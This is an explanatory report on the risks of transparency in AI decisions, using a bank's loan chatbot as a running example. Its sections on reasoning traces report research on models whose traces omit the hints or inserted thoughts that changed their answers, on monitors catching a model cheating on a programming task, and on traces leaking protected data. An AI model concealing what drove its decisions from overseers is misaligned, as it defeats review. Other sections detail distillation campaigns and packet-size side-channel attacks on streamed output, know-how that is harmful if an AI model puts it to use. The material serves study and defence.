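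The affected share can be large even when people guess the rule well. People who change their features to meet a rule usually go only as far as they think they must, so many end up close to the boundary, where a slight misjudgement means refusal. In one simulated population, the price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when each person had seen only a few decisions. It levelled off at about 30 points, even though people's estimates of the rule were almost perfect by then.

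Ghalme and colleagues also used data on 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper. Hiding the rule raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen few decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had the least information, the lender refused about half of those who were creditworthy and would have been approved under a published rule. People with few contacts on the platform had fewer decisions to learn from. One applicant, who would have qualified with their true details, had seen mostly refusals, changed the application because of them and was refused.

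These results apply to a lender that uses a rule designed for applicants who know it, hides that rule, and does not know what applicants believe the rule is. A lender that can predict their beliefs can design its rule around them. The price of opacity can also be negative, and in some cases a secretive lender makes fewer errors than the best possible transparent one. The loan experiment used real requests but simulated the applicants' reactions, and it treated the platform's risk scores as the truth instead of using actual repayments. It therefore shows that secrecy can backfire, but not how often it does in real lending.

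*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies partial disclosure, in which the decision maker releases a set of possible rules that includes the true one. The lender in the first example, with its limit of 20, could say that the applicant's debt must fall by either 10 or 13. Suppose both seem equally likely. Disguising 13 units would cost the first applicant 6.5, which is more than the loan's value of 6, and disguising 10 would cost 5 for an even chance of the loan, so this applicant gives up. The applicant who can repay at 0.45 per unit would spend 5.85 to be sure of the loan, which is just worthwhile. Partial disclosure separates the two here only because repaying is cheaper than disguising. If disguising were cheaper, the same disclosure could deter the applicant who would repay.

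### Tests for when secrecy is justified

Legal scholars have tried to identify when the risk of gaming justifies secrecy. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) assesses gaming and the measures against it by their effects on accuracy, fair distribution, efficiency and autonomy. Under this approach, a secret rule that improves accuracy could still be hard to justify if it leaves people unable to influence decisions about their own lives, or if only the well connected can find out how it works.

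Bambauer and Zarsky distinguish four gaming strategies, and Cofone and Strandburg illustrate three of them with a drug smuggler. If the authorities treat a last-minute plane ticket bought with cash as a warning sign, the smuggler can buy early with a credit card (altered conduct), hack the airline's records (altered input), or send many innocent travellers who fit the profile (obfuscation). The fourth strategy is avoidance, such as a drunk driver taking a road without a checkpoint. Cofone and Strandburg regard altered conduct, including avoidance, as the only realistic threat from disclosing most models, because falsifying records held by third parties is difficult and obfuscation is usually too expensive.

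Their own test has three parts: how closely the measured features are tied to what the decision maker really wants to know, how easily people can change those features, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions. An employer who tells a short applicant that a shelf-stacking job favours tall people runs no risk of gaming, because the applicant cannot grow. Disclosing that a lender considers debt does little to help people game the decision, since everyone would guess it, but disclosing the exact limit might help them. A change that makes someone more deserving is not harmful gaming. Nor, in their view, is a deception that corrects the model's error, such as changing a name on an application to avoid racial bias.

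Cofone and Strandburg conclude that decision makers can often disclose which features they use without disclosing the weights. They also argue that complex models are hard to game because a person would have to coordinate changes to many features. That argument is weaker for a service that provides counterfactuals, because a counterfactual lists a combination of changes that would alter the decision.

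They add that decision makers have their own reasons to exaggerate the threat of gaming. An organisation can often make its model harder to game by measuring something closer to what it wants to know, but secrecy may be cheaper for the organisation, and the public bears much of the burden. A claim that disclosure would lead to gaming therefore needs evidence.

### Gaming as a reason for official secrecy

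SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare and tax fraud, linked files from different public bodies and gave points for each warning sign, with more points for less likely signs. People whose total passed a threshold could be flagged for investigation. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, even from the court, arguing that citizens could otherwise adjust their behaviour.

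The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) gives no example of gaming where it reports the argument that knowing the rules makes it easier. Parliamentary documents had already disclosed some warning signs, such as a sudden rise in a bank balance, or several garages and vehicles in one person's name. A claimant who knew about the second sign could register a car in somebody else's name. Other signs are harder to game, because the data come from official files and changing the data might mean giving up the fraud.

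The court accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the state could use risk profiles against it. But it held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life, partly because nobody could verify how the model worked or whether it discriminated against poorer people or immigrants. The state had used the model only in what it called problem districts. The court objected to secrecy without other legal safeguards to compensate, rather than to all secrecy, and it did not order the government to disclose the model.

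In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt asked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most state benefits, for its data protection assessments of anti-fraud tools that use profiling or machine learning. The DWP released them with redactions, arguing that disclosing the rest would help fraudsters. The First-tier Tribunal upheld the refusal in March 2026 (*Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor*), although the DWP disclosed further material during the hearing.

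The DWP gave the tribunal press reports of two benefit frauds. In one, seven people used stolen identities. In the other, five people obtained £53.9 million with false documents, resubmitting rejected claims until the department paid. The tribunal noted that nothing suggested either group had used knowledge of how the DWP processes data. The second fraud shows that criminals can succeed by trial and error even when the rules are secret.

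One DWP witness said that criminals exchange information to commit fraud, but did not know whether this included non-public information about the department's systems. Another knew of several cases in which the DWP suspected outsiders of trying to obtain such information. The tribunal did not give significant weight to the department's opinion, but it found that criminals change their behaviour when they know which area is under scrutiny, just as a thief avoids security cameras. It called this "a common sense conclusion". The tribunal also heard evidence in private, so the public record does not show everything it relied on.

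The tribunal's analogy fits information about which benefits the DWP is checking better than it fits information about bias. Criminals who learn which benefits are being checked can target other benefits instead, which is avoidance in Bambauer and Zarsky's sense. The tribunal found that most of the redacted text did not concern bias or automated decisions, so releasing it would have done little to help the public understand either.

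The Information Commissioner's Office's *Department for Work and Pensions (Central government)* (2024) allowed the DWP to withhold some details of its machine learning models for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. The campaign group Foxglove later obtained information about a DWP fraud algorithm. It concludes in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that, to the best of its knowledge, the algorithm does not cause unfair targeting of disabled people. Secrecy had kept the public from checking a fear that this information helped to dispel. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee as saying that departments must be open about machine learning to secure public confidence.

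The case for secrecy is weaker when a program applies eligibility rules than when it looks for signs of fraud. In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), Spain's Tribunal Supremo ruled that the government should release the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. According to *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026), the judgment undermines the usual intellectual property and national security justifications for secrecy. The risk of gaming would also be a poor reason to hide such a program, since a household that really changes its circumstances to meet the legal conditions is entitled to the discount.

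## What a visible reasoning trace shows and gives away

A reasoning trace can help someone check an AI decision because it may contain reasons that the answer leaves out. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and a loan officer adds a note to one file saying the applicant seems unreliable. The model refuses the loan, and its answer cites only the applicant's debt. If the trace mentions the note, a reviewer can see that the note may have influenced the decision. The reviewer can rely on the trace only to the extent that it faithfully reflects how the model reached the decision.

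### How often traces omit what drove the answer

Researchers often measure faithfulness by planting hints. They ask a model a question with and without a misleading hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a particular wrong answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the trace or the answer mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight model, with these results:

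| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The trace mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, and the answer mentioned it in about 33%. A reviewer who read only the answers would have missed most of the hints. In 11.8% of cases neither mentioned the hint, so a reviewer who read both would have missed it too.

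The 88% probably overstates faithfulness, because the study searched for keywords and would also count a trace that repeated the hint but gave another reason for the answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the measured rate depended heavily on the judging method. A language model judge rated 69.7% of cases as faithful, while a method based partly on keywords rated 82.6% as faithful. The two differed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that tempt a model to agree with someone. Traces acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints involving rule-breaking. The loan officer's note is closer to social pressure, so the trace may well omit it.

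A reasoning trace can reveal influences on an answer that the model leaves out when asked for its reasons. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts into models' traces and found that they changed the answers, but the models did not disclose this to the user. In one example, the inserted thought was an instruction to leave Einstein out of a list of great scientists because the model hated humans.

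### Monitoring traces and monitoring answers

An imperfect trace can still help a reviewer catch more than the answer alone would. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this with 13 evaluations in which a second language model, the monitor, tried to work out what the first had done. Some changed the first model's environment and tested whether the monitor could tell why the model's behaviour had changed. Others used problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and tested whether the monitor could identify the steps taken. The rest tested whether the monitor could predict something the researchers could measure independently, such as whether the model had cheated on a programming task.

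In almost every setting, monitors that read the traces did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also found that a smaller model reasoning at length can perform about as well as a larger one reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, though the smaller model uses more computation.

The main exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with the user, where the traces revealed very little. This fits the weaker results for social pressure in *Lie to Me*. Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, improved monitoring, but helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply without the new trace.

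These results concern models from 2025, such as GPT-5 Thinking. In two large training runs, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, did not make traces much harder to monitor, but it warned that much larger runs might do so.

A bank can use reasoning traces to find problems but not to rule them out. A trace that mentions an applicant's nationality gives the bank a reason to investigate, but the model may have taken nationality into account even if the trace doesn't mention it.

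### Personal data that the answer withholds

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested how reasoning models handle private data when acting as personal assistants. They created 20 fictional users, each with 26 details such as name, age and health conditions, and eight tasks such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment. For every combination of user, task and detail, they asked each model about the detail, which it should share only if the task required it. They also told the models to replace personal details in their traces with placeholders.

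The eight reasoning models rarely complied. DeepSeek-R1 used placeholders in about 5% of its traces, and the others in about 1% or less. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one real detail, and the share was about half for six of the eight. These figures include details that the model was right to share, so they don't measure how often a trace reveals something that the answer withholds.

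Green and colleagues read a sample of the leaking traces and found that about three quarters of the leaks were simple recall. For example, a model asked for the user's age tends to write the age in its trace before reasoning about whether to share it. When the researchers made three models reason for 1,050 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 175, the privacy score of the answers rose by about 10 percentage points on average, but the share of traces with private details also rose, by about 12 points.

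In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) measured how often a trace reveals what the answer withholds. The study placed three fictional people's records in the *system prompt*, the instructions that the organisation running a service gives the model before the user writes anything. One was the logged-in user, and the instructions forbade the model to disclose the other two people's data. In one test, a hospital patient asked the model to correct a false social security number for another patient. The Swiss model Apertus 8B refused in its answer, but its trace contained the real number.

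Across four families of reasoning models, 3% to 49% of replies, depending on the model, contained protected data in the trace but not in the answer. Turning on reasoning could reduce leaks in the answers while increasing leaks in the output as a whole. With Qwen3 8B, it cut the share of answers that leaked from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies then leaked in either the answer or the trace. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked protected records in its answers, but half of its replies exposed them once the trace was included. For Gemma 4 31B, that share was only 3%.

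Reasoning can leak information even if the trace is hidden. When users asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of people who had one and 25% of people who didn't. For the other people without a diagnosis, it usually answered "no". The model looked up the diagnosis in its trace before responding, so a refusal suggested that the person had one.

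Traces can also contain conclusions the model drew itself. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested models that combine information from several tools. With reasoning turned on, the share of answers that leaked fell from 89.4% to 81.4%, but some traces contained a sensitive conclusion that the answer left out.

Telling a model to keep personal data out of its trace did not significantly reduce leaks for any model that Otroshi Shahreza tested. One likely cause is that models follow instructions poorly while they reason. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* that Qwen3 8B followed 87% of a benchmark's instructions in its answers but only 39% in its traces. They trained six models to follow instructions about the format and style of their reasoning, using no examples about privacy. The models' privacy scores rose by an average of about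 22 percentage points on each of two tests, though their answers sometimes became less useful.

### Internal rules

A trace can disclose an organisation's rules even more directly than a counterfactual can. Suppose the bank's system prompt tells the model to approve a loan if 3 × income − 4 × debt is at least 50. For an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20, the trace might contain this calculation:

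3 × 30 = 90; 4 × 20 = 80; 90 − 80 = 10; 10 < 50, so refuse.

The applicant now has both weights and the threshold, without further queries or geometry. A trace can just as easily reveal rules written in words, such as an instruction to check for fraud whenever an applicant has recently changed address. Someone who wants to game the decision would find such a rule more useful than the reasons in a refusal letter.

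The closest measurements concern other secrets in the system prompt. In the study by Otroshi Shahreza, the system prompt contained both confidential records and the rule protecting them, and Olmo 3 7B Think reproduced records in up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data. In one test by Puerto and colleagues, the system prompt contained a password and a confidential fact and forbade the model to write either in its trace. Training raised one model's privacy score on this test by 52 percentage points, so before training it must have leaked in more than half of the cases. These results make it likely that traces repeat rules too, but they don't show how often.

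Traces can also reveal how a model applies a rule. Otroshi Shahreza found that, in its traces, Apertus often applied the confidentiality rule to some parts of a record but not to the part the user had asked it to correct. A user who can read these traces learns which kinds of request get past the rule.

The harm depends on whether the rules were secret. In 2024 Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps, and OpenAI published its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave. A trace that repeats published text discloses little. But a bank that builds a service on such a model writes its own instructions, which the provider's published documents don't include.

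Traces can also contain harmful content even when the final answer is safe, according to studies that Green and colleagues cite.

### Why traces help a competitor more than answers do

Researchers call the model that a competitor trains by distillation the *student*. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, write the quantity that this training minimises as

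L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, q).

Here q is the question, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the collected output, and p is the probability that the student assigns to each token, given the question and the earlier tokens. L is small when the student predicts every token well, so each token is a separate training example.

If the bank's model outputs only "refused", the student must learn to go from the application to the decision in one step. This is hard because a language model can do only limited computation for each token. If the output includes the calculation above, the student can learn to multiply, subtract and compare in turn, and each step it writes down helps it with the next.

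Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* that student models trained on a larger model's reasoning traces scored about twice as high on mathematics and programming tests as those trained on its answers alone. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that tens of thousands of traces are enough to give a student reasoning abilities comparable to its teacher's.

A student model learns from how the teacher works through a problem as well as from the facts in the trace. Ding and colleagues removed expressions such as "hmm" and "wait" from the traces and moved each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that led to it. The edited traces kept nearly all the information, but a large student's score on a mathematics competition fell from 54.2% to 46.9%. Words like "wait" add little information but have a large effect on training because the student assigns them low probability.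 Moving the conclusions forward trains the student to state results before deriving them.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria et al., 2026) studied the sentences that most influence the rest of a trace. Many of them plan the next step, express doubt or check earlier work. After the student trained on traces of mathematics problems, the overlap between the five sentences that mattered most to it and the five that mattered most to the teacher rose from 0.33 to 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1. This modest increase suggests that the student picks up some of the teacher's habits of planning and checking. The paper also cites studies in which distilled models matched their teachers at a fraction of the cost, and others in which they lost the teachers' safety training.

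### The reported distillation campaigns

Large American developers say competitors are already trying to collect this material. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, data about the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms.

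Only a minority of these exchanges were attempts to obtain Claude's reasoning. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million and mainly targeted Claude's programming and tool-use abilities. Moonshot AI, with over 3.4 million, later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek, with over 150,000, had Claude write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. This gave DeepSeek a substitute for Claude's raw traces, which Anthropic does not show customers.

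Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini output its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises. The range of questions suggested an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it detected the campaign in real time and protected the traces. More generally, it attributed attempts to copy its models to companies and researchers around the world, and saw no direct attacks on its most advanced models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks.

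OpenAI made its accusations in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives the same month. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes OpenAI's claim in the memo that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect the outputs of US models for distillation. OpenAI also said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used third-party services to hide where their requests came from. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the report.

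*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) names the three companies that Anthropic had accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The US agencies allege that the six have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They list extracting reasoning traces among the companies' more advanced tactics.

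### How much distillation explains

The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for a November 2026 report, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

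The documents show that distillation is common in Chinese industry, but not how much it contributed to any leading model. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Distillation is also legal and widespread elsewhere, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs for building competing models.

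The number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation contributed either. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic has attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, but that the published figures do not measure the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector. Measuring its effect on a particular model would require comparing that model with a similar one trained without outputs from American models, and only the accused companies could easily do that.

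Both sides also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips and argues that Chinese progress seems to discredit them only because people overlook distillation. Chinese developers would rather credit their own engineers. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, the models' future progress will show more clearly than their present abilities how much they depend on distillation.

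### What open traces offer users and researchers

Developers who release a model's weights give up control of its traces, but they have less reason to hide them because anyone can already copy the whole model. Others, including competitors, benefit from this openness. DeepSeek has been accused of distilling American models, while other researchers freely train on traces from its own R1, as Puerto and colleagues did when they built their training data.

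Much of what researchers know about leaks from traces comes from open models. Green and colleagues tested only open models, partly because many commercial services don't return raw traces. Lu and colleagues did the same because the major providers' terms restrict such work. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether the hidden traces of commercial models contain as much private data.

Users of open models can see more of the reasoning behind a decision. A bank that runs one can keep the trace of every decision, find the step where the model misread an applicant's income, and plant hints to test what influences the model. Readers also seem to value detail. In a small questionnaire by Ding and colleagues, the 31 participants clearly preferred edited but nearly complete traces to summaries, which they judged less informative.

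The bank must also keep the traces from the wrong people, which can be difficult even if no customer sees them. Some systems leave earlier traces in the conversation so the model can refer back to them. Otroshi Shahreza removed another person's record from the system prompt after the first reply, then asked the model what it had found. Of the 57 conversations where the record had leaked only into the first trace, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of it in the second reply in eight.

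## What streaming an answer exposes

A bank that shows its reasoning traces and answers only to the right customer can still leak information through the way it delivers them. Someone watching the network can measure the encrypted text as it arrives, and the customer can read the start of an answer before the bank has checked the rest.

Services stream so that users don't have to wait for a long answer to finish. According to OpenAI's *Streaming responses*, the company's interface sends the whole output once it is complete unless developers turn streaming on. Each piece of a sample stream in the guide contains about one word.

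### How packet sizes reveal word lengths

Data crosses a network in units called packets. Chatbots usually encrypt theirs with TLS, the standard encryption for websites, which hides the text but not its size. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relationship as

size(encrypted) = size(plain) + C,

where C is a small constant. The formatting around each word adds another roughly constant amount. In an example from Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, the packet with the token "Port" had a length of 95 bytes and the packet with "ug" had 93, so everything except the text took up 91.

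Suppose the bank's chatbot sends "We cannot approve your loan" one word at a time, in packets that each add 91 bytes to the text. Each word after the first includes the space before it, so the pieces have 2, 7, 8, 5 and 5 characters, and an eavesdropper sees packets of 93, 98, 99, 96 and 96 bytes. Subtracting 91 gives the length of every word. But "We gladly approve your loan" produces the same packet sizes, so the eavesdropper needs the rest of the answer to tell the two apart, since a refusal usually continues differently from an approval.

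Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained a language model to reconstruct AI assistants' responses from the lengths of their tokens. The model used each reconstructed sentence as context for the next and learned the stock phrases that assistants repeat. The attack accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%. Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy varied widely with other prompts and models, and noted that an attacker cannot check which guesses are right.

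The eavesdropper has to be somewhere along the route, such as on the same Wi-Fi network or at the internet provider.

### Recognising one sensitive topic

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tried to detect whether a conversation was about one chosen topic, which is easier than reconstructing its text. They had a language model generate 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on packet sizes and timing and tested them on 20 phrasings the classifiers had not seen.

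Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the attacker flags. Flagging more conversations raises recall but usually lowers precision, so the paper's main measure, the *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC), averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect attack scores 100%, and guessing would score about 46% here, because nearly half of the test conversations were about money laundering. The attack scored above 98% on 12 of the 28 models. The paper's text gives this number as 17, but in its results 17 is the number of models above 97%. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

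On a real network, conversations about any one topic are much rarer. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an attacker would find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

The test was too small to establish that. The published figures imply that it contained about 2,340 unrelated conversations, so "100%" means no false alarms among those. A single false alarm would be a rate of about 4.3 per 10,000. With one target conversation for every 10,000 unrelated ones, an attacker at 50% recall catches half a target on average, so precision would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.3), or about 10%. Precision for four of the 17 models does drop from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. Microsoft's own account of the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), warns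 that the precision figures are projections limited by the amount and variety of the data.

The unrelated questions also made the task easier. A random sample from Quora probably contains few questions about tax evasion or fraud, which might produce similar answers. However, the attack improved with more training data, and a real eavesdropper could observe several messages from the same person.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) later tested broader categories in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recording 60,000 exchanges with ten open models that they ran themselves. Their classifiers identified which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as programming or summarising, from the response traffic alone. Their accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The abstract gives 76.7%, but the detailed results do not support that figure.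 The study used only 60 different prompts, though it tested each classifier on prompts left out of its training data.

### Reconstructing whole conversations

*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover both the user's prompt and the model's response. The attacker first records thousands of example conversations, along with their traffic, in the same application the victim uses. NetEcho then finds the examples whose traffic most resembles the victim's. One language model writes a response that fits both these examples and the lengths observed in the victim's traffic, and another guesses the prompt.

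The researchers report an average success rate of 95% on medical and legal conversations, but they count an attempt as successful if the reconstruction is at least 50% similar to the original. That threshold is easy to reach for the medical prompts, because they all ask which disease on a list fits a patient's symptoms. The examples that NetEcho started from already scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the victims' prompts, and the attack changed this by at most 0.02. For legal prompts, it raised the similarity from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58.

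The results for responses are stronger evidence of a leak. For a chatbot built on GPT-4o that streamed one token at a time, the character-by-character similarity rose from 0.32 to 0.85 on medical responses and from 0.42 to 0.86 on legal ones. When the attacker watched GPT-4o's own API, which puts about two tokens in each packet, the similarity reached only 0.47 and 0.49.

Reconstruction also became less accurate as responses grew longer. In a larger test with 100 legal topics, some rare, the attacker collected 80,000 examples for $1,000 and recovered 88% to 98% of conversations, depending on the interface. An eavesdropper on a general-purpose chatbot would struggle to collect examples of everything people might ask. A bank's loan assistant is an easier target because its conversations are repetitive and any customer can record some.

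### Padding, batching and dummy packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three remedies on GPT-4o mini, a model on which the attack was unusually hard to weaken:

| Remedy | AUPRC without it | AUPRC with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

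*Padding* adds meaningless text of random length to each piece without delaying the text. If the chatbot adds ten characters to "cannot" and three to "approve", the packet sizes no longer reveal the word lengths.

A score of 93% after padding can still mean many false alarms when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, one model with a score of 93.4% had a projected precision of 0.4% at 50% recall, or about 250 flagged conversations for each correct one. But at 5% recall, the attacker still had no false alarms in the test. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its padded Azure service too low to be a practical threat. That is plausible for this attack but not certain for better ones.

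Padding also leaves the timing and grouping of tokens visible. To produce text faster, some services generate several tokens ahead and keep those that pass a check, so predictable passages arrive in larger groups. Zhang and colleagues report that padding leaves their attack with only this grouping to use. Their classifier still identified the right topic out of ten 54% to 73% of the time for DeepSeek's services, but only about 11% of the time for GPT-4o, which is close to guessing. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reprints an abstract describing an attack that used such patterns to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent, with over 75% accuracy for each of four fast-generation methods. When the models' output was more random, accuracy for one method fell to 24%, still well above the 2% expected from guessing.

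*Batching* sends several tokens together. A packet containing "We cannot approve" reveals only the total length, 17 characters including spaces. In simulations by McDonald and Bar Or, batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. Results on real services were mixed. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 at a time, and the attack scored 83.5%. At 50 tokens per second, a batch of five delays text by at most a tenth of a second, and a batch of 55 delays it by about a second.

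*Dummy packets* carry no real text, so they don't delay the answer, but adding only a few gives little protection. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the classifier still identified the topic of 94% of legal conversations with DeepSeek's programming interface at a dummy rate of 20%. Its accuracy fell to 24% at a rate of 50%. For the GPT-based chatbot, accuracy was still 90% at a rate of 50% and fell to 39% at 100%.

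Hiding only packet sizes or only packet timing is not enough. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed packet sizes from their classifier's data, accuracy fell from 67% to 59%. Removing timing instead lowered it to 60%. A service can hide both by sending packets of equal size at a constant rate, whether or not it has text to send. For web traffic, *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) puts the extra bandwidth for one constant-rate scheme at over 100%. A lighter scheme described in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) adds about 31% to bandwidth and 34% to delay.

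*From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) shows that lower-overhead remedies can fail. In a test on traffic between AI agents, padding to a few standard sizes used 1.5 times the bandwidth, and dummy packets used 1.2 times. An attacker trained on the protected traffic still scored 0.99 against padding and 0.98 against dummy packets, compared with 0.167 for guessing. Only constant-rate traffic combined with fresh identifiers reduced the attack to chance.

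A bank can avoid exposing the sequence of packets by not streaming, but the answer's total length and response time remain visible. Microsoft cites a 2024 study in which the number of output tokens revealed sensitive properties of a request, such as the language a user was translating into. An observer could easily tell a one-line approval from a full page of reasons for refusal, so the bank would also have to pad its letters to the same length and send them after the same delay.

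### What providers have deployed

In 2024, Cloudflare added random padding to traffic from the models it hosts and to traffic it relays for other providers. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers of their attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI addressed it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or had not responded by November 2025. According to the documentation for one of OpenAI's programming libraries, padding is on by default, but customers who trust their network can switch it off to save bandwidth.

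These measures may not protect a bank's customers. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of deploying a model and found full protection only in the large providers' own chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A bank that builds a chatbot on a provider's model receives padded or batched text, unpacks it, and typically streams it to the customer one token at a time. The provider's protection ends at the bank's server, so the bank has to add its own.

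It is less clear how well the providers' padding worked by late 2026, because the tests of commercial services date from 2025 and Pouryousef and colleagues ran their 2026 experiments on their own server. Users who can't tell whether a service protects its traffic can turn off streaming where possible or use a virtual private network (VPN), which Microsoft recommends as extra protection.

### Text that cannot be recalled

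Suppose the bank's chatbot starts an answer with "The other applicant at your address owes £42,000". A check that runs alongside the stream may detect the breach only once the amount is on the screen. The application can delete the sentence, but the customer may already have read or copied it.

OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes immediate streaming as faster but less safe than waiting for every check to finish. Checking each piece as it arrives adds the least delay, but one word rarely shows whether a sentence is harmful. OpenAI's streaming guide warns that partial text can be harder to evaluate.

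Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two modes. The default filters text before the application displays it. The asynchronous mode is faster, but Microsoft advises against it for applications that cannot remove text afterwards. tianpan.co's *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, similarly suggests that developers who stream text immediately should design the screen so that users can see retractions. A retraction can replace a wrong answer before the customer acts on it, but it can't undo the disclosure of private information.

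A short buffer is a compromise. According to the blog, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software by default collects 200 tokens before checking and releasing them, and includes the previous 50 tokens in the check to catch problems that cross from one batch to the next. At 50 tokens per second, the user waits about four seconds for the first text. If a problem began in the previous batch, the user has already seen that part when the check detects it. Larger batches give the checker more context and an eavesdropper fewer packets to measure.

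The quality of the check matters as much as the length of the buffer. Cisco documents a gateway that can hold the first 1,024 bytes of an answer and then scan the text again each time it grows by at least 500 characters. These scans match only fixed patterns and do not use a language model to judge the content. They might catch an account number but miss a sentence that reveals a customer's illness in ordinary words.

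Of these approaches, only checking the whole answer first lets the bank review the full text before the customer sees any of it. OpenAI can return moderation scores with a generated answer and tells developers to review them before displaying it. Even when the answer is streamed, the scores arrive only after the model has finished. A few seconds' delay matters little for a loan decision, so the bank has no good reason to display unchecked text.

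### How longer reasoning affects both problems

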